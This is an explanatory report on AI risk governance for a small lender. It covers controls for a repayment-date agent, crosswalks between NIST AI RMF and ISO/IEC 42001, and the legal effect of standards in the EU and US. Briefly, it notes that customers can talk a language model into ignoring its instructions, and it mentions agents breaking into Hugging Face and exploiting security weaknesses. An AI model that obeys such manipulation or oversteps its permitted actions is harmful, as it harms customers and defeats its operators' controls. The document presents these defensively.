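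6. If the withdrawal is permanent, the lender closes the supplier's access to its data and obtains proof that the supplier has deleted its copies.

Anyone on duty should be able to stop a system, but only the person who signed for its release should be able to restart it. This will cause a few unnecessary stops, but they do much less harm than a manager waiting until Monday for permission to stop a system. The lender should practise stopping the system at least once a year. Morrison Foerster says that under the OCC framework, a bank may also test its arrangements for suspension and recovery when a use has serious consequences or involves a lot of autonomy.

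Replacing the chatbot is simpler. It answers about 55 questions a day, and at five minutes each, staff could answer them by phone in less than five hours.

### When the chatbot can act

Suppose the lender now lets the chatbot change repayment dates. The chatbot has become an AI agent, a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, and its risk level rises under the OCC's factors. The customer could check a wrong answer before acting on it, but a wrong change to her account can make her miss a payment before she knows about it.

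Most of the baseline still applies, but several parts need more work:

| Part of the baseline | What the agent requires |
|---|---|
| Inventory and owner | The same entry, with the new power added |
| Impact assessment | New entries for missed payments, late fees and fraud |
| Testing | Whole tasks in a copy of the loan system, including hostile requests |
| Human oversight | Approval by staff for unusual changes |
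| Logs | A record of each action as well as each conversation |
| Monitoring | Automatic limits, because harm can build up in minutes |
| Incident plan | A way to reverse what the agent did |

Testing needs more work because errors accumulate over a task. To change a date, the agent has to identify the customer, find the right loan, understand the request, check the rules and enter the new date. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all five succeed about 95% of the time (0.99^5). With 2,000 changes a year, about 98 would go wrong, even though each step looked reliable when tested alone.

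The most important addition is a limit on permitted actions. The lender might let the agent move one payment by up to ten days, once every six months, on loans with no missed payments. The agent would refer all other requests, and any customer who mentions money trouble, to staff. The loan system should enforce these limits by rejecting every other change. Writing them into the chatbot's instructions is useful but much weaker, since a customer may persuade a language model to ignore its instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend both clear instructions and the least access the task requires, and advise organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit security weaknesses. Their advice is mainly for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they note that the practices may also apply to deployers. The lender's agent is far less capable than the ones that broke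 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, but the same limits would protect its customers from ordinary mistakes.

A cap on the number of actions helps too. The agent would make five or six changes on a normal day. If the loan system stops accepting changes after 20, a fault that would otherwise move every customer's payment will affect 20 people before someone investigates.

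For each action, the lender should record the time, the customer's request, how the agent confirmed her identity, the old and new dates, the rule that allowed the change and the model version. The agent must not be able to alter this record. With the old date on file, staff can reverse a mistake in a minute, at least until the payment falls due. The agent should also show the customer the new date and wait for her to confirm it. The lender should then message her through another channel in case someone else was using her account.

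It would be sensible for the lender to start by having staff approve every change by hand, which would be the safest form of oversight and take little time at six changes a day. If the agent later handled 600 a day, staff would approve them almost unread, so it would be better to have them review the unusual cases and a random sample of the rest.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, is official guidance on agents for ordinary businesses. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), it has four parts: assess and bound the risks at the start, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable end users to act responsibly. The government updated it in May (Digital Policy Alert, *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic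 AI* explains that the framework is voluntary and also covers agents bought from others, and that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The lender therefore could not blame the language-model company for a wrong repayment date. The part on end users needs some care here, because customers can reasonably check a date on a screen but cannot supervise the agent. A notice telling them to be careful should not make them bear the consequences of its mistakes.

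Customers may soon use their own agents to deal with lenders. The OCC framework mentions outside agents that interact with a bank through its usual channels. A customer's agent might ask the lender's agent for a later payment date every month, or a thief's agent might try thousands of accounts in an evening. The loan system's limits would still apply to both, but the lender would also need to check that the customer had authorised the agent and limit how many accounts anyone can try.

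The lender should also ask whether it needs an agent for this task. A web page where customers log in and choose from a short list of permitted dates would do the same job and could fail in far fewer ways.

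## Using one set of controls for both standards

The lender can use its test report on the credit model as evidence for the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as well as its own baseline. If three teams keep separate lists, someone has to file the report three times, and when the software company releases version 5, at least one list will probably still show the results for version 4. A control register avoids this by listing each control once, next to the requirements it helps to meet and the evidence that it works.

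### Building the register

The lender should start from what it actually does. If it started from the standards, it would need a row for each of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories and for every clause and control in ISO/IEC 42001, and many of those rows would describe the same few tests and reviews. For each control, the lender can:

1. write down the action and who is responsible for it
2. name the baseline requirement that it meets
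3. find the AI RMF subcategory whose result it helps to produce
4. find the matching clause or Annex A control in ISO/IEC 42001
5. name evidence that someone can open and check, with a date and a model version
6. judge how well the two standards match

A crosswalk, a table that matches the parts of one document to those of another, helps with the fourth step. NIST publishes one from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 but does not grade the matches, so the lender has to do that itself. In the register below, a match is full if the evidence meets both items completely, and partial if it leaves some of either item unmet. A match is topical if the two items share a subject but evidence for one proves little about the other.

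| Control for the credit model | Baseline requirement | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive accepts the remaining risk | Named responsibility | Govern 2.3 | 6.1.3 (added) | Signed release decision | Partial: 6.1.3 also requires a treatment plan |
| The lender sets a limit on wrongful refusals before testing | Testing | Map 1.5 | 6.1.1, risk criteria | Dated page with the limit | Full |
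| Staff assess the effects on applicants | Impact assessment | Map 1.1 | 6.1.4, A.5.4 | Assessment with the reviewer's comments | Partial: Map 1.1 also covers test metrics |
| Staff compare the training data with the lender's applicants | Checks on data | Map 2.3 | A.7.4 | Comparison for version 4 | Partial: Map 2.3 also covers the design of tests |
| Staff test each version against the limit | Testing | Measure 2.5 | A.6.2.4, A.6.2.5 | Test report for version 4 | Partial: A.6.2.5 also requires a deployment plan |
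| Officers can override the model, and a manager tests whether they catch mistakes | Human oversight | Map 3.5 | A.9.3 (added) | Written duties, results with planted mistakes | Partial: A.9.3 covers all objectives for responsible use |
| Staff watch inputs, refusals and repayments | Monitoring | Measure 2.4 | 9.1, A.6.2.6 | Monthly figures, alarms and responses | Partial: A.6.2.6 also covers repairs and support |
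| A second officer reviews disputed refusals | Appeal | Measure 3.3 | A.8.3 | Log of appeals and reversals | Partial: A.8.3 covers reports of any harm, but not appeals |

"Added" marks a reference that fits the control in the published standard but that the crosswalk does not list for that subcategory. For Govern 2.3, for example, the crosswalk lists leadership, the AI policy and management reviews but omits Clause 6.1.3, where ISO/IEC 42001 requires approval of the residual risk.

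Only one of the eight matches is full. The partial matches still save work, because the lender can do the common part once and then add what is missing. A test report and a two-page deployment plan would cover Measure 2.5, A.6.2.4 and A.6.2.5. The chatbot can use much the same rows, with shorter evidence and a complaints line in place of appeals.

### Checking the crosswalk against the published standard

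NIST's crosswalk refers to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, so the lender has to check each reference against the published standard. All the references in the register above are still correct. The crosswalk mostly cites the guidance in Annex B rather than the controls in Annex A. The numbers correspond, so B.7.4 is the guidance on control A.7.4. The lender should cite the Annex A number, because its Statement of Applicability has to cover the controls but not the guidance.

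Three entries in the crosswalk have the wrong title:

- Map 1.5 points to "6.1.1 Objective", but the published title of Clause 6.1.1 is "General". The reference is still right, since the clause covers risk criteria.
- Govern 3.2, on roles in human oversight, points to "B.3.2 Management review inputs". B.3.2 is about roles and responsibilities, so the number is probably right and the title wrong.
- Map 1.4, on business value, points to "B.2.2 Customers". B.2.2 is about the AI policy and B.10.4 is about customers, and either could be the intended reference.

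The crosswalk puts some correct references in odd places. It lists B.8.4, on telling users about incidents, against Measure 2.1, on documenting test sets, but not against Manage 4.3, on telling people about incidents. A lender that copied the crosswalk without reading either standard would file its incident plan with its test-set documentation.

The crosswalk has a more serious gap because it starts from the AI RMF and so cannot show what ISO/IEC 42001 requires beyond that. It includes all 38 Annex A controls but not Clauses 4.2, 6.3 and 8.1. Clause 8.1 requires an organisation to control outside products and services relevant to its management system, which for the lender includes the credit model. The lender should therefore also go through ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause and look for requirements that have no row in the register.

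NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists this crosswalk as provided by Microsoft. NIST warns that a listing does not imply that either document fully covers the other. It requires a listed crosswalk to reflect the AI RMF accurately but has no such rule for the other document, which may be why the wrong titles are all on the ISO side. A crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42005, the impact assessment standard, also refers to a draft. In it, NIST (2025) matches Govern 2, on accountability, to the standard's steps for allocating responsibilities and approving an assessment.

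### Reading a match

A plain crosswalk shows only that two items are related. In NIST's *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (2024), a guide to mapping security and privacy documents, NIST warns that such tables save people only a little time, because they still have to read both items in context. The guide offers more precise labels, and three of them apply well to the lender's register:

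- **Example of:** one item is a way to achieve the other, but not the only way. Reviewing disputed refusals is one way to let people report harm, and a complaints line is another.
- **Integral to:** nobody can achieve the second item without the first. Monitoring is integral to A.6.2.6, which names it as part of the minimum.
- **Precedes:** one item has to come before the other. The lender must set its limit on wrongful refusals before it can show that the model is within the limit.

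NIST's guide also covers mappings that treat each item as a set, so one item can equal, contain or overlap with another. A large bank with several hundred controls may want that precision. For a small lender, the labels "full", "partial" and "topical" are enough, provided someone writes down the reason for each.

Topical matches cause the most trouble because they look the same as other matches in a plain crosswalk. Govern 1.6 calls for an inventory of AI systems, but NIST's crosswalk matches it to five items on the data, tools, computers and people behind a system, none of which requires a list of systems. The crosswalk matches Govern 1.7, on withdrawing systems safely, only to A.6.2.6, which covers monitoring, repairs, updates and support but not withdrawal. A company could therefore satisfy all the matched controls without having an inventory of its AI systems or a plan for withdrawing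 them.

Most matches are also many-to-many. B.5.4, on effects on individuals, is matched to 16 of the 72 subcategories, and Govern 4.3, on testing and sharing information about incidents, has nine ISO references. If the lender ticked every subcategory linked to its impact assessment, it would seem to have completed more than a fifth of the AI RMF with one document.

A second crosswalk, between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on managing AI risk, gives slightly more detail. INCITS/AI, a US standards committee, revised the crosswalk in August 2025. It matches only the four functions, but NIST notes whether a function matches "all sub-clauses" under a heading or just "specific sub-clauses". Map, for instance, matches the parts of risk identification that deal with assets, sources of risk, events and consequences, while the part on identifying existing controls is under Measure.

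This crosswalk also lists Clause 6.2, on communication and consultation, as having no counterpart in the AI RMF. That is debatable, because the same table matches Clause 5.4.5, on establishing communication and consultation, to Govern, and Govern 5 is about feedback from outsiders. The entry may mean that the AI RMF has no separate step for consultation during a risk assessment. A crosswalk should explain its "no match" entries as well as its matches.

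*NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026), a practitioner's register, links each of the 72 subcategories to controls in Saxton's own framework, with reasons, a grade of "direct" or "partial", and a level of confidence. The controls meet 47 subcategories directly and 25 partially. In a companion table, *ISO/IEC 42001* (Saxton, 2026), they meet 48 of 65 items directly and 17 partially. These totals are weak evidence because they are self-assessed, and the grades were drafted with AI assistance one day and reviewed the next. The format is still worth copying because readers can dispute a stated reason more easily than a bare tick.

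### Two attempts at a single scheme

Dhiman tried to reconcile ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act. He collected the main concepts from the official texts and the literature, matched them across the three documents, and sorted them into five layers and eight domains. The layers are ways to compare the documents: their purpose, what they govern, how they treat risk, which controls they contain and what evidence they produce. The domains cover the work itself:

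- accountability
- risk and impact assessment
- data
- transparency and records
- human oversight
- robustness, accuracy and security
- monitoring
- suppliers and general-purpose AI

The domains would make good headings for the lender's register, and Dhiman expects them to stay stable when laws and deadlines change. But the matches within them are broad. Under human oversight, he refers to "Annex A oversight controls", although Annex A has no control devoted to human oversight and only mentions it in the guidance on several other controls, including A.9.3. Dhiman illustrates the scheme with a hospital system and a credit-scoring system but did not field-test it. He proposes a field test on a set of real systems to measure how much duplicated work the scheme removes and how many gaps it finds.

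Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), who work at the AI governance software company Credo AI, listed 50 AI risks in *The Unified Control Framework* and grouped them into 15 types. They wrote over 100 controls to address these risks, then merged those that overlapped, leaving 41. Each control addresses 4.1 risks on average, so a typical risk has three or four controls.

To test the set, they mapped it to Colorado's AI Act of 2024. They report that the 41 controls covered 13 of 14 requirements, although elsewhere they count 12 requirements. The uncovered requirement was a deployer's duty to disclose algorithmic discrimination it discovers. They then added a 42nd control, for incident response. This fills the gap only if the incident process includes disclosure, since a company can investigate discrimination without disclosing it. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law, as Dhiman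 notes.

Eisenberg and colleagues also interviewed six employees of an AI governance company about the risks. They drafted instructions for each control with two language models, and a panel of seven reviewed the instructions. These steps do not show that the controls work. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how far the controls reduce risk and that nobody has independently assessed whether following the controls achieves compliance.

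Their most useful idea for the lender is to keep one general control and vary the tasks under it. For example, under a control to test for fairness, an employer in New York City would add the calculation required by the city's law on hiring tools. The lender could likewise keep one testing control for both its systems, measuring wrongful refusals for the credit model and wrong answers for the chatbot.

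### Why some matches fail

Some matches fail because the AI RMF governs a risk process, ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation, and the EU AI Act governs particular systems. NIST's crosswalk matches Measure 4.2, which is partly about whether a system performs as intended, to the internal audit in Clause 9.2.1 of ISO/IEC 42001. But that audit checks whether the management system follows its rules, so the lender could pass it with a model that performs badly.

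The size of a risk can also differ between the documents. Suppose the lender would have earned $60 on each loan that the model wrongly refuses. With 400 wrongful refusals a year, the lender loses $24,000, while the applicants lose $200,000 at the earlier estimate of $500 each. If the register has a single column for the size of a risk and the finance team fills it in, they will probably enter the smaller figure.

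JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's research centre, describes a fundamental difference between international standards and the Act. The standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. ISO/IEC 42001 fits that description less well than ISO 31000, because it defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", without mentioning objectives, and requires an assessment of the impact on people. It also lets an organisation adopt its own sector's definition of risk, including one written for product safety. Two certified companies can therefore mean different things by "high risk". The lender should record its own losses and the applicants' in separate, labelled columns of its register.

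A legal classification does not depend on measured risk. If careful tests showed that the credit model wrongly refuses only one applicant in a thousand, the lender might reasonably rate the remaining risk as low, but the model would still be high-risk under the EU AI Act. Conversely, if the chatbot misled one customer in twenty about charges, the lender should treat it as a serious risk whatever its legal label. Dhiman advises recording the legal classification and the measured risk separately, not averaging them. This seems right, since a "medium" halfway between a legal "high" and a measured "low" would misstate both.

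### A data policy as false proof

Suppose the lender asks for proof that the credit model's training data are sound. The software company sends its company-wide data policy, which requires all data to be accurate, complete and up to date. A lender employee enters the policy as evidence for Map 2.3 and A.7.4 and marks the match as full.

The crosswalk makes this mistake easy. It lists eight ISO references for Map 2.3, including A.7.2, which requires an organisation to define, document and implement processes for managing data. The policy is fair evidence for part of A.7.2, so an organisation could easily treat it as evidence for Map 2.3 and the other seven references too.

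Under A.7.4, the company must define data quality requirements and ensure that the data meet them. The policy only defines requirements, and not very well, because ISO/IEC defines data quality as meeting the organisation's requirements "for a specific context". Here the context is a model that recommends decisions on this lender's applicants. Even if every record were accurate, complete and up to date, the data would still cover only borrowers with at least three years of credit history. If one applicant in ten has a shorter history, the lender would be using the model on 4,000 applications a year for which the training data have no comparable cases.

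Proper evidence would be specific to the model and its version. The company could send a table that breaks down the borrowers in the data by length of credit history, region, year and loan size, and the lender could compare it with the figures for its own applicants. The company could also check a few hundred records against the original loan files and report the errors. The lender's own tests on past borrowers cannot replace this evidence, because they check the model's results rather than the data.

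The corrected register would have two rows. The first lists the policy under A.7.2 as evidence about the company. The second lists the comparison under Map 2.3 and A.7.4 as evidence about the model, with a note that loan officers decide the short-history cases themselves. The second row is also the relevant one for EU law, because the JRC expects European standards to require data measures tailored to the risks of the particular system. Dhiman makes a similar point about controls that apply to a whole organisation.

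Reviewers can catch most false matches of this kind by asking whether the evidence would look different if the model were bad. The policy would read the same if the training data were full of errors, so it cannot show that the data are sound.

### Which to adopt first

Starting with the AI RMF suits an organisation that has few AI systems, needs to understand their risks soon and has no customers asking for a certificate. It can begin with one system and a handful of subcategories. A US lender can also use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts the AI RMF to financial firms. The US Treasury says this version suits institutions of varying size. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that the framework's 230 control objectives are sorted by a firm's stage of AI adoption. At two hours each, all 230 would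 take one person about 12 weeks, so a small lender should do only those for its own stage. Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* says many of the objectives come with assigned owners and types of evidence, which would help the lender fill in the register.

The drawback of starting this way is that nobody outside has to check the work, so it is easy to put off dull parts such as internal audits. Catching up on them takes months if a customer later asks for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

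Starting with ISO/IEC 42001 suits a company like the credit model's supplier. If it sells to 100 lenders and each sends a yearly questionnaire that takes ten hours to answer, it spends 1,000 hours a year on answers that a certificate could partly replace. Starting there suits a company with an existing security or quality management system even better. The danger is that the company spends a year writing procedures before anyone tests the model, which the standard does not require. Its introduction states that the order of the clauses does not imply an order of work, so the company can start with a risk assessment of its main product and write the procedures as it learns what they need to contain.

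Dhiman also suggests starting with ISO/IEC 42001 as the overall management system, then using the AI RMF as the method for managing risk and treating the AI Act's duties as the binding minimum. This order makes sense for the companies he had in mind, which are large cloud companies with security certificates and central compliance teams. A lender with two AI systems, however, would be building a large management system to govern very little.

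An organisation whose system is subject to a binding rule, or soon will be, should put its legal duties first. A federal agency cannot make up for a missing minimum practice with progress on a voluntary standard. Nor does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate fulfil the legal duties of a company that sells high-risk systems in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standard's goals and definitions do not align with the quality management system the EU AI Act requires.

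However, laws change faster than good practice does. A company that had organised all its controls around the sections of Colorado's 2024 law would have had to reorganise them when the state replaced it. With a register, it could have kept the controls and evidence, changed one column and looked for new gaps.

The lender would do best to start with the lending laws that already bind it. It can then use the AI RMF to find and test the risks of both systems, and fill in the ISO/IEC 42001 column of its register as it goes. Filling in the column takes little effort while the work is fresh, and if an investor asks for a certificate in two years, the lender will already know which parts are missing.

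## What following a standard counts for in law

A standard has no legal force of its own, but it gains some when a statute, a supervisor or a contract refers to it. Under a statute, following the standard can create a presumption of compliance or give the company a defence. A supervisor can take it as a sign of good management, and a contract can require it. If a rejected loan applicant's lawyer complains and the lender replies that it follows the AI RMF and most of ISO/IEC 42001, whether this helps the lender depends on the law behind the complaint.

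### The presumption of conformity in the EU

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes how a text becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect:

1. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies. For the AI Act, it sent a request to two of them, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023 and an amended one in 2025.
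2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, drafts the text. Commission officials attend and advise but have no vote.
3. Anyone may comment on the draft during a public enquiry.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard reflects the law.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a standard cited in the Official Journal of the European Union is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The standard has no such effect before it is cited. The presumption mainly helps a software company if its compliance is later disputed. An authority that disagrees then has to show what is wrong, whereas a company that has not followed a cited standard has to persuade the authority that its own methods are good enough.

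The presumption of conformity matters more for some biometric systems, because a provider that applies cited standards in full can assess its own system instead of paying an outside body to do it. The provider of a credit model may assess its own system whether or not it applies the standards.

The first standard written for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. It applies to providers of AI systems in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

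EN 18286 covers Article 17, which requires providers to run their work under written procedures. A software company that follows the standard can therefore claim the presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not for the accuracy of its credit model or the quality of its training data, which matter much more to an applicant who is refused credit.

### Why the EU did not use ISO/IEC 42001

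ISO/IEC 42001 was already available, and adopting it would have saved years of drafting. The Commission assessed whether it could cover Article 17 and concluded that it was unsuitable, finding "foundational differences" in the meaning of "risk" and in the overall objective of the two management systems. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. The decision fits the Joint Research Centre's broader criticism that international AI standards tend to put organisations' objectives first.

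Another reason not to treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of meeting Article 17 is that the company chooses the certificate's scope, whereas Article 17 applies to every provider of a high-risk system.

A company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not have to start again. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the sales page for the British edition, presents reuse of that work as one of the new standard's advantages. Procedures for documents, training and internal audits should carry over fairly easily, but the company would still have to add procedures for the Act's specific duties, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

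### The missing risk-management standard

The European standard on AI risk management, EN 18228, is still a draft, so the Commission has not cited it. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. The draft does not cover managing the risks that organisations face, which addresses the Commission's complaint about whose risks count. The software company could not use it to manage the risk of fines or lost customers.

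The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, according to *AI Risk Management*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. Suppose the software company sets its limit at four wrongful refusals in a hundred and documents its reasons. It might then comply with EN 18228 and, once the Commission cites the standard, claim the presumption for its risk management. Because the criteria must be objective, an authority has some room to ask why the limit is four and not one. The answer will probably depend on what other providers have chosen, which is a good reason for a regulator to collect and publish their limits.

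The delay in writing standards also helped to delay the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives late standards as one reason why compliance was a heavier burden than expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The new dates are in an amended Article 113, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains:

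- 2 December 2027 for systems in the uses listed in Annex III, including the credit model
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I

The extra time may still be tight. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the risk-management standard appears on schedule in March 2027 and takes as long, the Commission will cite it in early July, five months before the credit model's deadline. A software company that waits for the citation to start work will probably be late. It could start from the draft and adjust its work to match the final version later.

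If a standard is late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so, but was considering guidance to fill the gaps. If the European Parliament or a member state formally objects that a cited standard does not satisfy the law, the Commission must decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The lender's register should therefore record when someone last checked that the citation was still in force.

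### A defence in court

In American states, by contrast, following a framework may help a company after something has gone wrong. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, including developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, after giving the company 60 days to correct the violation. Penalties for a violation that cannot be corrected range from $80,000 to $200,000.

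A company is not liable under the act if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, such as testing. An internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

The act names the Generative AI Profile, not the AI RMF. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 presumably qualify as other recognised frameworks, which matters for the credit model because that model is not generative. Because the act refers to the latest version, a lender that keeps to the July 2024 profile could lose this route when NIST publishes a new one. The lender can still tie its baseline to a fixed version, as long as someone compares it with the latest version whenever NIST updates the profile.

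Following the framework is not enough by itself. If the lender had adopted all 72 subcategories of the AI RMF but learned of the violation from the attorney general, it would probably not have this defence. This rule seems sensible because it rewards a company for looking for violations. Without it, a cautious lawyer might advise the lender not to test its model for discrimination, because the results could become evidence against the lender.

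However, the defence would seldom matter for the credit model. Under the Texas act, a disparate effect on a protected group does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. A model that wrongly refuses 400 people a year through ordinary error breaks none of the act's prohibitions, so the lender would not need the defence. The defence also does not apply to claims under federal lending law, where a refused applicant is more likely to seek a remedy.

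Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covered high-risk systems in areas such as lending, went further. As Dhiman notes, it recognised both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. The company also had to discover and cure the violation, so a certificate alone would not have been enough there either.

Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026. A statutory defence ends with its statute unless the new law repeats it. A lender in Colorado should therefore not rely on the 2024 wording and should have a lawyer check whether the new law contains a defence. A company that had paid for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mainly to gain the Colorado defence would have made a poor investment.

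### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors can influence a lender even when no statute mentions a standard. The model-risk guidance of April 2026, which covers the credit model, is not enforceable. Under rules US bank regulators adopted in 2021, examiners may not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance.

Guidance still affects how examiners judge a bank. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank bought a credit model and never tested it on the bank's own applicants. She cannot report a breach of the guidance, but she can ask how the bank knows that the model complies with lending law. If the model has caused large losses, she may also conclude that the bank is run unsafely. A bank that followed the guidance could show her test results. These are useful evidence, but they create no presumption in the bank's favour, and she can still find that the tests were poor.

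The OCC's framework of November 2026, which would apply more to the chatbot, has even less legal weight. According to Morrison Foerster, it sets neither supervisory expectations for banks nor enforceable requirements. It also states that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. If the chatbot misstates the early repayment charge, a bank cannot excuse the error by showing that its risk tiers match the OCC's example.

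The framework may be more useful to banks as a limit on examiners. It directs examiners to tailor an examination to the bank's size, complexity and risk profile, and it says that banks should not have to define a separate risk appetite for AI. A small bank could cite both passages if an examiner demanded a 40-page AI risk policy for one chatbot.

### Contracts and public promises

A voluntary standard becomes binding between two companies when one promises the other to follow it. This may be the most common way for the AI RMF to acquire legal force in the US, where, as Dhiman notes, agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. What the buyer can enforce depends heavily on the wording:

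| The software company promises to | What the lender could enforce |
|---|---|
| Follow the NIST AI RMF | Very little, because the company can choose which subcategories to adopt |
| Keep an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope includes the credit model | The right to leave if the certificate lapses, provided the contract says so |
| Supply only versions that wrongly refuse no more than 1% of good borrowers in an agreed test | A repair or refund when a version fails the test |

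If the lender can get only one of the promises, it should ask for the third, which is the hardest to obtain and doesn't refer to any standard.

Contracts usually protect only the parties to them. If the software company's liability is capped at a yearly fee of $60,000, the lender can recover at most that amount for a faulty version. The applicants might lose $200,000 in a year but would generally have no claim under a contract they did not sign. The lender could partly correct this by promising in its own loan terms to reconsider any decision affected by a fault.

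Public promises can also have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary data-protection scheme. A lender that advertises a chatbot as "NIST-compliant" takes a similar risk, particularly since NIST does not certify anyone. The lender would be safer stating what it did, such as testing the chatbot on 300 customer questions, and keeping the results.

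The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is one such public promise. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so no company can yet claim to meet them.

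The accord is voluntary and the lender is not a party to it, so the lender could not sue if a signatory failed to hire an auditor. But if one of the six supplies the chatbot's language model, the lender can ask to see the auditor's findings. It could also try to get the commitment written into its contract, although a small customer probably has little chance of changing such a company's standard terms.

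### What the lender could claim

The table assumes that the law in question applies to the lender, and that the lender has done the work described in earlier sections.

| Legal effect | What the lender could claim | What it could not claim |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | That its supplier follows EN 18286, if the supplier can prove it | A presumption for its own duties as a deployer, or one that the model is accurate |
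| Texas defence | That its own review found the violation while it substantially followed a recognised framework | Protection from federal lending law |
| Supervisors' guidance | That it validated the credit model along the lines of the April 2026 guidance | That examiners have approved the model |
| Contracts and commitments | The remedies that its own contracts give it | Any right under the White House accord |

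In the EU, the lender would need its own quality management system if it became a provider, for example by letting the chatbot assess who qualifies for a loan. It could use EN 18286 to build one. Under Article 17, a bank or other financial institution counts as having met most of this duty if it follows the EU's rules on internal governance.

None of these claims would fully answer the applicant's lawyer. The lender's best evidence would be its file on the applicant, with the reasons for the refusal and the second officer's review.

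### The dispute over safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. The Texas defence is one, and the EU's presumption is similar but weaker. Supporters argue that such rules give companies certainty and encourage them to adopt good practice. BSI sells EN 18286 and advertises easier conformity assessment and lower exposure to liability among its benefits. Despite BSI's commercial interest, the argument has some force, because the AI Act calls for "appropriate" accuracy and a small software company cannot afford to argue with authorities in several countries about what that means.

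Companies are more likely to follow a standard if doing so reduces their legal risk. As an invented example, suppose that following a standard costs the software company $100,000 over three years, and that without it the company has a 5% chance of a $3 million fine in that time, or an expected fine of $150,000. If the standard's legal effect reduces the chance to 1%, the expected fine falls to $30,000. That $120,000 reduction is $20,000 more than the cost of following the standard. Without any legal effect, the company would have to recover the cost through better products or more sales, and many companies would not follow the standard.

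The same calculation supports the main objection to safe harbours, which is that they reward paperwork. The company gains its $20,000 even if the credit model wrongly refuses as many people as before. The company might even test the model less, since further testing costs money and adds no protection.

The Commission does check standards for this weakness. Its criteria include clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and reproducible tests that demonstrate compliance objectively. In February 2025, it reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems, including with the level of detail in their technical requirements. The criteria are good but hard to apply to a quality-management standard, which mostly governs procedures, or to a risk-management standard that lets the provider set the limits.

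A legislature can attach conditions to the protection a company gets for following a standard. The Texas and Colorado defences both require a company to find the violation, and Colorado's also required the company to cure it. For consumer loans, a law could go further and protect only lenders that test for wrongful refusals, stay within a limit set by the regulator and reopen the affected cases. Lenders would keep most of the legal certainty but gain much less from following a procedure as a formality.

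Another objection is that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, made this complaint to the Ombudsman. It had earlier objected that there were no meeting minutes or list of participants, according to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the standards bodies' code of conduct forbids them to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent.

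The Commission replied that the work needs technical expertise from industry, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It also pointed out that a small-business association leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and that trade unions lead the one on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. ANEC and three similar groups together receive about €4.2 million a year in EU grants for standards work of all kinds.

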